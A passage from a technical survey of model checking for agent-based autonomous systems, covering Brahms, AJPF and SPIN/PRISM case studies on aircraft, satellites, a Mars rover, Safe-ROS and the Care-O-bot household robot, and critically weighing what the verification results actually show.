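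Their larger example was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after ice had blocked its airspeed sensors. The Brahms model contains the pilot, the controls, the aircraft, two sensors, the weather and the degree of stall. Java PathFinder generated 28,648 states in two and a half minutes and confirmed that the modelled pilot could always correct the stall in time. This result depends on how the pilot is modelled. Whenever the stall level passes 0.5, one of his workframes can lower the elevator setting, and its effect is certain. Hunter and colleagues call him experienced, and they planned versions with more varied behaviour. The check therefore supports the claim that a pilot who read the situation correctly could have saved the aircraft. It does not explain why the real crew failed to, because the model omits their confusion, which any explanation would have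 to include.

In *Using Java Pathfinder to Reason about Agent Systems*, Raimondi (2015) tested directly on the graph whether a state is reachable in which the aircraft is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief that it is stalling is below 5%. A practical reason he gave for working with simulators is that developers often told him they could not translate their code into a model checker's language.

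The step from simulator to graph can itself change a model's meaning. Because a node records only beliefs and facts, two moments at which an agent is halfway through different activities may share a node, and the graph may then contain runs that the Brahms model lacks. Probabilities need even more care. Hunter and colleagues illustrate the 70% update with an edge of probability 0.7 to a new node and an edge of probability 0.3 back to the old one. If PRISM received exactly those two edges, every failure would lead to another attempt, and the update would eventually happen with probability

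0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3² × 0.7 + … = 1

In Brahms, the agent has one attempt and the probability is 0.7. A faithful export has to distinguish the moments before and after the attempt, even when no belief has changed.

### Running the agent program itself

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) described a more direct method for robots whose control logic is already a BDI program. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of Java PathFinder, checks agent programs by executing them. Programmers can build an interpreter for a particular BDI language from AJPF's toolkit of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions. Java PathFinder runs the interpreter, which runs the agent program, and the search backtracks through every choice. One model can include agents written in different languages, such as Gwendolen and GOAL.

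AJPF's properties use five operators, in which *ag* is an agent and *f* is a simple statement such as "the crate is in the workshop".

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | *f* follows from what the agent believes |
| G(ag, f) | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| I(ag, f) | *f* is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A(ag, f) | the last action to change the environment was *f*, by this agent |
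| P(f) | *f* is a percept, something true in the environment that agents can perceive |

The user combines these with "not", "or" and temporal operators. Since G now stands for a goal, AJPF's developers write "always" as □ and "eventually" as ◇. They write "until" as U. For the robot that had to fetch a crate, the property

□ (G(robot, delivered) → (G(robot, delivered) U B(robot, delivered)))

means that once the robot has the goal of delivering the crate, it keeps the goal until it believes it has succeeded, and that it does come to believe this. Brahms has no goals with which to write such a property. By combining P and B, a user can also require a robot to notice what is there to be noticed.

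The operators cannot be nested, so AJPF has no nested beliefs either. Each language's interpreter determines what counts as believing something. To reduce the number of states, AJPF usually checks properties only after an agent completes a reasoning cycle, so it can miss a condition that is true only briefly during the cycle.

Checking the agent program itself improves fidelity, because the verdict applies to the program that will control the robot and nobody has to write a separate model of the agent. Somebody still has to write a Java model of the agent's surroundings, including any person not represented by an agent program.

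AJPF is slower than SPIN. Dennis and colleagues repeated an old test in which one robot finds rubbish on Mars and another burns it. Using an earlier translation from AgentSpeak to PROMELA, SPIN had checked a property in 65 seconds, over 333,413 states. AJPF took nine hours over 23,655 states. It needed about 1.4 seconds per state, some 7,000 times as long as SPIN, because a single step of the agent can involve a lot of Java code.

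In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster adapted the idea of exporting a graph from the work on Brahms, so that AJPF executes the program and SPIN or PRISM checks the properties. Their test program was an agent that leads a satellite formation, in an environment where any message might or might not arrive after each action. AJPF alone took between 5 and 9.5 minutes to check each of five increasingly complex properties, about 37 minutes in all, and ran out of memory on a sixth. With the export, building a graph that covered all six took just under 9 minutes, and SPIN then checked them in a total of 48 seconds.

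PRISM also made it possible to calculate the effects of unreliable equipment. The same researchers modelled an uncrewed aircraft whose radar detects a potential collision 90% of the time and whose agent takes evasive action whenever it believes a collision is coming. As expected, PRISM gave a 90% probability of evasion. The researchers then added take-off procedures, an air traffic control agent and a navigation manager that might tell the aircraft to land or change its heading. With the same radar, the probability that the aircraft evaded a perceptible collision fell to 30%, because it was often following other instructions.

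### Whether a translation preserves meaning

If every run of the original model has a counterpart in the translation, every violation of an "always" property also appears in the translation. Extra runs in the translation may cause false alarms, but the user can check a counterexample by replaying it in the Brahms simulator. Missing runs are more dangerous because they can hide a violation, and when a property holds in the translation, the user has no counterexample to replay.

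BrahmsToPromela's simplifications mostly remove possible runs. The agents act in a fixed order, each activity has a single duration, and the first match is always used. When SPIN reports that a property always holds, it has therefore checked fewer behaviours than the Brahms model allows.

There is no proof that the remaining behaviours match either. Stocker ran the same scenarios in Brahms and in SPIN's simulation mode, compared the clock and the changes in beliefs and facts, and corrected the translator until the two agreed. For larger models, Stocker tested a handful of runs and judged whether the property ought to hold. Hunter and colleagues argue that a proof would be difficult because PROMELA lacks many of the features the semantics uses. Their Java simulator follows the rules of the semantics more closely, but they do not prove that it matches them.

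Two separately written tools handled the same ten properties of Bob's home with no reported disagreement, which is somewhat reassuring. But both follow the 2011 semantics, so both would share its errors. Comparing the tools would not reveal, for instance, that the semantics differs from the designers' account when an agent has been misinformed.

AJPF needs no translation of the agent program, but its user has to trust the interpreter. If the robot runs a different interpreter for the same language, the verification result applies to the robot only if the two interpreters behave alike. Dennis and colleagues compare this to choosing between two C compilers. As of 2011, they had not proved that their GOAL interpreter matched the language's published definition, though they thought a proof was feasible.

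Such a proof does exist for another BDI language, the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN). In *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (2022), Archibald, Calder and colleagues translated CAN into bigraphs, mathematical structures that represent how things are nested and connected, and proved the translation faithful. CAN-verify, a tool that Xu and colleagues presented in 2023, builds on this work but doesn't require users to work with bigraphs. It checks general requirements, such as whether a task can succeed, as well as properties that the user supplies. Also in 2023, Yang and Holvoet presented vGOAL, a language based on GOAL and designed so that software could automatically translate its programs for a standard model checker. The agents in the examples that introduced CAN-verify and vGOAL were drones, patrol robots and robots that move goods. None represented a person, although a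 modeller could write such an agent in CAN or vGOAL.

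## Representing the robot's control logic as an agent

Researchers can represent a robot's control logic as an agent in two ways. They can transcribe the rules or state machine that already control the robot into an agent, as they did with the Care-O-bot household robot, or they can write the robot's high-level decisions as a BDI program, verify that program and then run it on the robot. Transcription suits robots that already exist, but the proof applies only to the transcribed model. A copying error or a later software update can make the robot behave differently from the model without anybody noticing. Running the verified BDI program avoids this mismatch for the high-level decisions, but engineers have to design the robot around the program.

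In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) wrote the control logic of an unmanned aircraft twice, first as a PROMELA model with rules such as "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right", and then as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans. Neither was the software of a real aircraft, so they had to assume that standard engineering checks would make the real software match what they had verified. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) narrowed the gap between the verified agent and a real aircraft by connecting a verified Gwendolen agent to a flight simulator, where it flew a virtual aircraft.

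### Verifying choices relative to beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain how to verify a BDI program that controls a physical machine:

1. Separate decisions from continuous control. On their satellites, ordinary control software fires the thrusters and follows a path, while the BDI program chooses where to go and what to do if something breaks.
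2. Turn sensor data into beliefs. A program called the abstraction engine receives numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, and passes on only what matters to a decision, such as that a thruster is broken.
3. Read off from the abstraction engine's code every belief it could pass on, and from the other agents' code every message they could send.
4. Replace the outside world with a program that supplies these beliefs and messages at random whenever the agent acts. AJPF explores every combination.
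5. Check what the agent chooses, given what it believes.

The properties change accordingly. Instead of □ ¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, the researchers check

□ B(agent, ¬bad)

so that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is a weaker requirement, which a robot without sensors would meet. Similarly, "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that it has happened".

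The inputs can arrive in any combination, so nobody has to model orbits or earthquake rubble. Facts about the world are added as explicit assumptions. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. The researchers used AJPF to show that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors are right, that its motors take it where it believes they do, and that the person stays in one square. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since a person who moves may never be in the same square as the robot. In a detailed simulation of the site, this assumption could easily have gone unnoticed in the code.

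As a simplification, the method treats reasoning as instantaneous, so the inputs change only when the agent acts. The check therefore does not cover an order that arrives while the agent is still deciding what to do.

### A satellite formation

The main case study was a group of satellites flying in formation. The team had tested the code in simulation and on a physical test rig before verifying it. Each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The times below are for a dual-core laptop.

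| What the check allows | What AJPF confirmed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster breaks | If planning succeeds and plans work, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One particular thruster can break | The same, if switching fuel lines always repairs it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of three thrusters can break | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
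| A leader directs four satellites and changes the formation | If all four respond, then whenever the leader believes they form a square, it will eventually believe they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Each time the agent acts, it may receive any of four combinations of beliefs in the first check, 16 in the second and 256 in the third. Extending the second property to all three thrusters made the model too large to build in a reasonable time.

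The checks found cases the programmers had missed. A thruster might break after the agent had abandoned its manoeuvre, or a thruster the agent had just repaired might report a fault again. The agent had no suitable plans for events in those orders, so the team added some. Earlier simulations had included a "gremlin" agent that broke hardware on purpose, but they had not revealed these cases.

None of the results in the table establishes that a satellite is where it believes it is. That takes a separate argument about the sensors, and Dennis and colleagues show with a car's cruise control how the two kinds of argument fit together. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars in a lane will not collide if each obeys a formula for safe following distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit, and verified that it still accelerates only when it believes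 the distance is safe:

□ (A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe))

This check represents the driver as two beliefs, "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes". AJPF also explored the case in which both are true. The researchers considered it debatable whether including this case was too cautious, since a faulty sensor could report both. This is a minimal model of a person, but it assumes nothing about how sensibly the driver uses the pedals.

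### The same decision as a pilot

Regulators assume that a pilot is competent, but if a program makes the pilot's decisions, somebody has to provide evidence that the program is competent. At the time of the 2014 study, British guidelines required an unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as a crewed one, to behave equivalently, and to be transparent to other airspace users.

Nobody has a complete description of how pilots decide, so Webster and colleagues used the rules that pilots have to follow. The British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, from which the 2011 study took three rules:

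- when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right;
- an aircraft near an aerodrome makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise;
- an aircraft does not taxi without permission.

The researchers expressed these rules in terms of the Gwendolen agent's beliefs. The first became "whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its direction is to the right".

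The rules for turning right and turning left conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. In the PROMELA version, the researchers resolved this by adding an exception to the left-turn rule for when something is approaching. A pilot would probably do the same, but the rule as they quote it has no such exception, so the check compares the program with one reading of the rules. Other rules are much harder to put into a formula because they depend on what is likely or on what another pilot intends.

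Pilots also need airmanship, which includes recognising when it would be dangerous to follow a rule. For the 2014 study, the researchers interviewed experts and derived 15 of the 23 properties from what they said about airmanship. A check with AJPF showed that one version of the agent broke a requirement, and the team traced the error, corrected it and repeated the check. The agent's beliefs, such as "an object is approaching", contain no distances, so the researchers built an environment model that included distance and time to verify the rule about staying at least 500 feet from other aircraft. That result depends on how well the model represents flight, which they proposed to assess against the simulator.

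"The same decision as a human operator" can thus mean that the program, given certain information, obeys a formal version of the rules that bind a pilot. Fisher and colleagues argue that we judge people in much the same way, regarding someone as behaving safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose what they think is safest. This is a reasonable standard for the choice itself, but people also decide what to look at. A pilot may notice smoke or an odd vibration that is not on the program's list of possible beliefs, and the check does not compare the program with the pilot in such cases. It also does not show that the program would do what a particular pilot would do, since real pilots sometimes break the rules, for both good and bad reasons.

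A human remains responsible even when the agent makes the decision. Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, noted that safety clearances for unmanned aircraft required a qualified operator who was ultimately responsible, and that there was no clear path to certifying a machine for decisions reserved for pilots. The 2014 study also relied on a remote pilot, who sets the agent's goals and can take control at any time. The model does not include this pilot, so the checks do not cover a badly timed takeover.

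### Connecting the agent to a robot's software

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that connects a robot's components. Each component runs as one or more nodes, and nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. A BDI agent can run outside ROS and communicate with it through a bridge, which turns incoming messages into beliefs and the agent's actions into outgoing messages.

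*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) describes a Gwendolen agent connected in this way to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. People on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, and each message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. The agent in the simulation patrols a set of waypoints without waiting for orders. It should skip any waypoint where radiation is high and should not open the rover's arm and mast in strong wind. The researchers checked different parts of the system with different tools.

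| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | AJPF | After ordering a move to waypoint A, the agent eventually believes it is there |
| The agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover | The rover is never at waypoint B while radiation there is too high |
| Commands to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every command eventually gets a result |
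| Assumptions about the surroundings | Monitors that intercept ROS messages as the system runs | Wind and radiation readings are always positive |

Only AJPF checked the program that controls the simulated rover. Cardoso and colleagues wrote the Dafny and FDR4 models by hand because they did not consider it feasible to verify the C++ and Python code directly. Deploying the verified agent closed the gap between model and code for the rover's decisions, but the gap remained for the surrounding software. The researchers left it to future work to link the four sets of results.

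### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) gave their agent a much smaller job. A wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store using standard ROS navigation software, which is unverified. A separate safety agent receives readings from the robot's laser scanner and must stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. An interceptor node between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes speed commands through unchanged, but replaces them with zero when the agent sends a stop signal.

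The safety agent is a Gwendolen program with a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

When the agent comes to believe that it is too close to something, it sends the stop signal and adds the belief that it has stopped. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so "immediately" became "eventually" in the property that the researchers verified:

□ (B(agent, too close) → ◇ B(agent, stopped))

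They then ran inspection missions in simulation and in a laboratory. The agent stopped the simulated robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot away from unsafe areas. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

The tests are better evidence than the proof. Because the plan itself adds the belief "stopped", the property would hold even if the stop signal never reached the wheels. The property may also be trivially true, because the program that stands in for the outside world during the check, as printed in the paper, can supply the belief "stopped" but never "too close". Unless "too close" comes from somewhere else, the agent never has a reason to stop.

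The interceptor shows the risk of transcribing a program into a model. The node is a Python program, but the researchers proved their results about a Dafny model of it. According to their description, the Python node lets the robot move again when it no longer receives stop signals. The Dafny model does so only after a message cancels the stop. This small difference determines when a robot beside an obstacle starts moving.

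Benjumea and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and accept that a simple hardware cut-off could do this agent's job. They hope to extend the agent to tasks a cut-off cannot do, such as guiding the robot back to the door. Such guidance would also help with another problem they raise, that a robot stopped beside a hazard is not necessarily safe.

### Correct decisions on false beliefs

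If the Safe-ROS scanner misses a pane of glass, the robot keeps driving, even though every property that AJPF verified still holds. Fisher and colleagues would call this accidental danger, as opposed to danger the agent knowingly chose. The distinction helps engineers locate a fault and may matter to a court, but it does not protect people in the robot's path.

The problem grows when beliefs come from machine learning. A programmer can define "fuel pressure below the threshold" exactly, but nobody has a formula for which camera images show a pedestrian. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop, gives the example of a vehicle that recognises a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing. A verified agent would then respond correctly to a false belief. The report also points out that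 some errors matter more than others. For example, mistaking a give-way sign for a 30 mph sign is much worse than mistaking it for a stop sign.

Researchers who verify agents usually reply that other methods should deal with perception. The workshop report recommends giving each perception component a contract that states its assumptions, operating range and confidence. Engineers can then check the component against the contract, and monitors can check during operation that the assumptions still hold. Some tools can also verify properties of a trained neural network. In one example from the report, researchers verified the networks that interpret sonar images for an underwater inspection vehicle, and some aspects of the whole control loop.

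This reply is logically sound. If the agent chooses well whenever its beliefs are true, and the other checks show that its beliefs are true, then it chooses well. In practice, though, the evidence about perception is usually a success rate on test data, which may not resemble the place where the robot works. Even if a sensor is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings are all correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

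Monitors help only if they have information that can expose the error. The rover's monitor would catch a negative radiation reading, but not a plausible one that was far too low. In the Safe-ROS prototype, the navigation software and the safety agent share one laser scanner, so both are likely to miss the same pane of glass. Adding a different kind of sensor would help, and the designers intend to make the two systems fully independent eventually. Even then, a proof about the agent's choices, a test score for perception and a record from the monitors would have to be combined into one judgement of safety, and Farrell and colleagues list how to do this as an open question.

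An operator might also catch a false belief, if the robot's software can show what the agent believed. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes sending all of a robot's information to a BDI agent and an "explainer" that work together. Suppose a robot in a nuclear waste store goes to waypoint C instead of B. When the operator asks why, the explainer reports that the agent believed there was an obstacle on the way to B, and can show an image of it. A safety inspector could also ask why the robot can't go to a certain place. The explainer would order the agent to go there as a dry run and report which rule prevents it.

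The paper presents a design and leaves the implementation to future work. The image is probably the most useful part of the answer, since an explanation based only on the agent's beliefs would repeat any mistake in them. But it works as a safeguard only if the operator asks the question, looks at the image and recognises the error in time.

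## A household robot checked against four models of its user

The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA designed the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with one arm, a tray and a synthetic voice, as a kind of butler. One of these robots works in the Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield where the University of Hertfordshire runs experiments with people and robots. The house has 59 sensors that detect things like an open fridge door, a flushing toilet or somebody on the sofa. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) transcribed the robot's rules into Brahms and used SPIN to check them together with a simple model of the resident. They then replaced the model of the resident three times, each time trying to make it more realistic. Because the robot's rules stayed the same, the study gives some idea of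 how much a verification result depends on the model of the user.

### From a rule to a workframe

The robot's high-level decisions come from a database of 31 default rules. Each rule has a list of actions and a condition, which the software checks against a table of sensor readings and stored flags. The rules cover the doorbell, an open fridge, medicine reminders and orders to go to the kitchen or the sofa. The study leaves out the ROS software that drives the robot. Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues also built a system that lets carers, relatives and older people add rules by teaching the robot new behaviours.

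One default rule lowers the tray when it is raised and empty. The robot turns its light yellow to show that it is moving, lowers the tray, turns the light white and updates its flags. In simplified Brahms, the rule becomes:

```
workframe lowerTray (priority 10, can repeat)
  when    tray raised and tray empty
  do      conclude light = yellow
          lower tray
          wait                          (1 s)
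          conclude light = white
          wait                          (1 s)
          conclude tray raised = false
          conclude tray lowered = true
```

Most database rules became one workframe each, because the two have nearly the same form. The last line sets the tray's state to lowered, so the tray can't jam in the model.

Rules that involve a conversation needed several workframes. For example, when somebody is on the sofa and the television is drawing more than 10 watts, the robot comes over and asks whether they would like to watch together. The person can use a tablet to tell the robot to watch, return to its charger or continue what it was doing. The modelled person always chooses to watch with the robot, so the SPIN verification did not cover what the robot does after a refusal.

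The model has four main agents. The robot agent contains the transcribed rules, and the house agent holds the sensor readings and passes them on. The person agent moves about and gives orders. A clock agent sends the time to the others and lets properties refer to it. BrahmsToPromela then produced the input for SPIN.

### Four requirements

Webster and colleagues checked four properties:

- if the robot believes that the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there;
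- if it believes that the person has told it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there;
- if somebody has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked about watching together, it eventually goes to the sofa and asks;
- if it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the person's medicine is due.

In symbols, the kitchen property is

□ (B(robot, B(person, kitchen order)) → ◇ B(robot, location = kitchen))

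The belief inside a belief is just the robot's own record of whether the person has given the order.

All four properties concern beliefs, but Webster and colleagues assumed that every sensor is accurate, so no agent in the model has false beliefs about the house. None of the properties has a deadline, so a robot that reaches the kitchen three hours after the order satisfies the first one. The medicine property requires the robot to know that the medicine is due but does not require it to tell anybody, although Webster and colleagues later describe the result as showing that the robot will always remind the person.

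The paper concludes that the robot is, with some degree of assurance, safe for a single resident. This is a strange conclusion, because the properties only require the robot to do something useful eventually and don't forbid it from doing anything harmful. Dixon's lecture slides, *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, give an example of a property that would forbid a harmful action, namely that the robot never lowers its tray while something is on it.

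### Four versions of the person

The original scenario runs from noon to 9 p.m. Every hour, the person sits down to watch television, goes to the living room, goes to the kitchen, sends the robot to either room, or does nothing. Each of the five actions has its own workframe. The person agent considers the workframes in order of priority, and each takes effect only with a certain probability, so the person may do nothing. The study relies on SPIN exploring both outcomes for each workframe, because otherwise the person would make the same choice every hour. Stocker's account of the translator left in doubt whether SPIN does this.

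Six options an hour for nine hours allow 6⁹, or about ten million, different days. SPIN needed only about 302,000 states to cover them, since many sequences of choices lead to the same situation. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, an earlier version of the study, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) needed 652,573 states for a scenario that ended at 6 p.m. They later attributed the reduction to a compression option in SPIN. Compression would explain why memory use fell from 10 gigabytes to 0.4, but it does not normally halve the number of states, so the model probably changed in other ways too.

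In 2014, Webster and colleagues called their model of the person basic and pointed out that real residents do much more than five things. They wanted a more realistic model, and the house's sensors could supply the data. In May 2013, one person lived in the Robot House for four days and 11 hours while software inferred the occupant's activities from the sensor data. The log has 569 entries, each giving an activity and the time it began or ended. For example, one pair of entries records that the occupant was in bed from 11:03 p.m. to 5:25 a.m.

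The second version of the person replays this log. A small program turned the entries into workframes that fire at exactly the recorded times, giving the person agent more than 500 workframes. Brahms simulated the whole log in ten seconds, but SPIN could not check the translated model because BrahmsToPromela uses symbolic names to track what each agent is doing, and SPIN allows at most 255 such names in one declaration. State explosion was not the obstacle, since a replay has no choices to multiply the states.

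SPIN could handle at most the first 21 hours of the log, so the remaining four-fifths went unchecked. Judging by the times in the paper, those 21 hours run from the occupant's bedtime on a Sunday to about eight o'clock on Monday evening.

A replay is a single run, so model checking it adds little beyond simulation except a test of the exact formula. The replay is useful mainly because researchers could compare it with what the real robot did on the same day. Webster and colleagues suggest this comparison but do not report making it.

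The third version keeps the activities but has no timetable. The person can choose freely among 26 activities, 22 from the log and four from the original version. However, the model allows only one activity at a time, while activities in the log often overlap. At 5:25:46 one morning, for example, the occupant went into the bathroom, and "toileting" began 15 seconds later while "in bathroom" continued.

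The fourth version allows for this. A program listed the activities in progress at each moment of the log and treated each distinct set as one option. For example, sitting in the dining area, having a meal and having taken medicine together form one option. The program found 133 options.

| Version of the person | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Six options an hour | 302,160 (576,317 for the television property) | 10 s (18 s) |
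| Replay of the first 21 hours | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 s |
| 26 activities, one at a time | 1,122,836 (1,300,161 for the television property) | 104 to 111 s |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4.2 to 4.6 million | about 14 min |

SPIN found no errors in any version. Checking the last version involved about 15 times as many states and took almost 90 times as long as checking the first, and it used around 6 of the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory.

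### How good the log is as a model of a person

The entries in a home activity log are inferred from sensor readings, though they are still better evidence of what somebody did than a programmer's guess. *Adapting Robot Behaviour in Smart Homes* (Duque Garcia, 2016) describes the recognition software's rule for making a hot drink, which gives the kettle a weight of 30, each of two cupboards 20, and the fridge and each of two taps 10. When sensors with enough combined weight have been active, the software records that the person is preparing a hot drink and keeps that activity switched on for five minutes, however long the person takes.

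Some of the 133 combinations may therefore come from the software. In the log, "preparing hot drink" and "preparing food" both began at 9:07:06 one morning. It is more likely that one kitchen sensor triggered both entries than that the occupant started two jobs at once. If each entry lasts for a fixed time, the two activities overlap in the log whether or not they actually overlapped.

The log also limits what the modelled person can do. Its 22 activities could form 2²², or about four million, different sets, but the final version includes only the sets that one occupant produced in four and a half days. This version lets those sets occur in orders that the occupant never followed, which is useful, but a resident with other habits would soon do something outside the model, as would the same occupant on a day with visitors or after a fall. Mistakes and tiredness appear only if the occupant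 showed them and the sensors could detect them.

### What "no errors found" supports

The checks support the claim that the modelled resident cannot prevent the robot from eventually meeting these four requirements, provided that the transcription is right, the robot's sensors are accurate and its motors carry out its commands. The results for some versions support this claim more strongly than the results for others.

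The properties about orders are conditional, so they hold trivially if the person never gives an order. The log seems to contain none. It lists what the house could infer about the occupant's activities, and Webster and colleagues had to add four options from the original version that the log lacked, almost certainly including the two orders. If so, the kitchen and sofa properties held in the replay because nobody told the robot to go anywhere. Webster and colleagues do not say whether they added orders to the 133 combinations, which also come from the log. Stocker checked that the triggering event occurs in the model of Bob's home, but Webster and colleagues do not report a similar check.

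Most of the added activities also make no difference to the robot. In Dixon's account of the default rules, the relevant sensors are those for the television, the sofa, the fridge door and the doorbell. The robot also responds to the time and to orders on its tablet. Sleeping and using the toilet multiply the states SPIN has to explore, but they give the robot nothing new to react to. A ringing doorbell would, but it never rings in the original version, and the paper doesn't mention adding it to the others.

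### A model that gave different answers

Several of the same researchers had also modelled the 31 rules without Brahms. In *The fridge door is open* (2014), Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand into the input language of the model checker NuSMV. In their model, which has no person in it, the sensors for the television, the sofa, the fridge and the doorbell can switch on or off at any moment, in any combination.

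They also included the robot's system of priorities and interruptions, which the Brahms study had left out. Each behaviour has a priority from 0 to 90, and a behaviour with a higher priority can interrupt some of those below it. The robot answers the doorbell at priority 70, warns about an open fridge at 60 and deals with the five o'clock medicine at 50. Going to the kitchen or the sofa has priority 40, and offering to watch television has 30. The medicine reminder, the trips and the television offer are interruptible.

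The kitchen and television properties are false in this model, which has 130,593 reachable states. NuSMV checked both in under 12 seconds. Dixon and colleagues wrote that they could not prove any of the properties from the earlier Brahms study, because a more important behaviour might run first or interrupt the one that the person wanted. In the Brahms model, only one behaviour could be triggered at a time, so no behaviour could delay or interrupt another.

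The printed rule for the fridge warning shows what could go wrong with an order to go to the sofa:

1. The person leaves the fridge open and uses the tablet to send the robot to the sofa. The robot sets a flag for this goal and starts moving.
2. The fridge has now been open for more than 30 seconds, so the warning interrupts the trip.
3. The robot goes to the living room and announces that the fridge door is open.
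4. As part of the same rule, it clears its flags for going to the charger, the table and the sofa.
5. It offers the person a choice between sending it to the kitchen and having it wait where it is.

The robot no longer has a record of the order. Unless the person repeats it, the robot may never go to the sofa, so the second property on the list fails. This can happen in ordinary use, because people do leave fridges open. A designer could restore the flag after the warning, or let the warning cancel the order and have the robot tell the person.

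Other counterexamples are less convincing. The doorbell can ring at every moment for ever, so the model includes runs in which the robot only deals with the door. Dixon acknowledges this in the slides and suggests tracking where the person is, so that the sofa can be occupied only when somebody is near it. A fairness assumption that the bell eventually stops would remove the endless ringing, but the sofa order would still fail in the run above, where the fridge interrupts only once.

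The 2015 paper does not mention the NuSMV results, although five of its authors had also worked on that study. The workframes printed in the paper also do not follow the robot's priorities. Lowering the tray and offering to watch television both have priority 10 in the workframes, but 0 and 30 respectively in the database.

### Whether four models are better than one

Webster and colleagues accept that no model can represent every aspect of a real person. They argue that each of their four models of the user still provides some assurance, that the four together provide more, and that modelling human behaviour in as many ways as possible increases confidence in the robot.

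The argument works best when the models allow different behaviour. If one model includes every run of another, a property that holds in all runs of the larger model also holds in the smaller one, so checking the smaller one adds nothing. The 26 activities include those of the original person, and the 133 combinations include everything the log records happening at one time. The match isn't exact, because the replay also keeps the real times and covers a night, but the four checks still amount to something closer to two.

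Shared assumptions are a more serious limitation. Suppose there is a fault in the robot's rules. Let *c* be the probability that something common to all the models hides it, such as a missing doorbell or wrong priorities. If nothing common hides it, let each of *n* models miss it independently with probability *m*. The probability that they all miss it is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ

With made-up values of *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5, one model misses the fault 55% of the time and four models miss it about 16% of the time. Adding more models would never bring the figure below 10%. The calculation also assumes that the models fail independently, but three of the four came from the same log.

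The four versions share the transcribed rules, the translator, the perfect sensors and the resident who always says yes to television, and differ only in what the person does. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the result does not depend on the details of the person's day, but we learn almost nothing from it about the parts they share. When Dixon and colleagues changed the treatment of priorities and sensors, the verdicts changed, so that one model was more informative than three extra versions of the person.

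Comparing separately built models can still expose some errors. *Verification for a Robotic Assistant* describes CRutoN, a program Gainer wrote to translate the robot's rules into NuSMV's language automatically, with little help from its user. Gainer tested the seven properties that Dixon and colleagues had checked and got the same result for each. This makes it less likely that a mistake in the hand translation caused the failures. It is weaker evidence that both models describe the robot correctly, because Gainer had studied the earlier model closely and used its results as the standard for the new one.

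*CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) later presented the tool. Automatic translation is useful in a house where the rules change, because a proof about the 31 default rules does not cover a rule added later. Users' own rules all have priority 0. Dixon suggests that software could check a new rule for conflicts as the user enters it, such as a reminder about a television programme at 2 p.m. that clashes with one about medicine. The models would need to represent time more precisely than they did.

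The robot had no formal specification to compare these models against, so the researchers had to work out how it schedules its behaviours by reading the rules and asking the developers at Hertfordshire. While reading the rules, they found a small bug, a wrongly set flag, that the model checker had not found. The developers also corrected a mistake in the modelling. Dixon and colleagues had assumed that only a higher-priority behaviour can interrupt another, but behaviours of equal priority can do so too. Going to the kitchen and going to the sofa have equal priority, so an order to do one can interrupt the other.

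## Human error, attention and timing

A resident may send a robot to the sofa because she has forgotten that she sent it to the kitchen a minute earlier. A plain BDI model of her would never do this, because it keeps each belief until something changes it, never overlooks a plan that applies, and follows each plan's steps in order. The modeller has to add forgetting, overlooking and slips (doing something other than what one meant to do).

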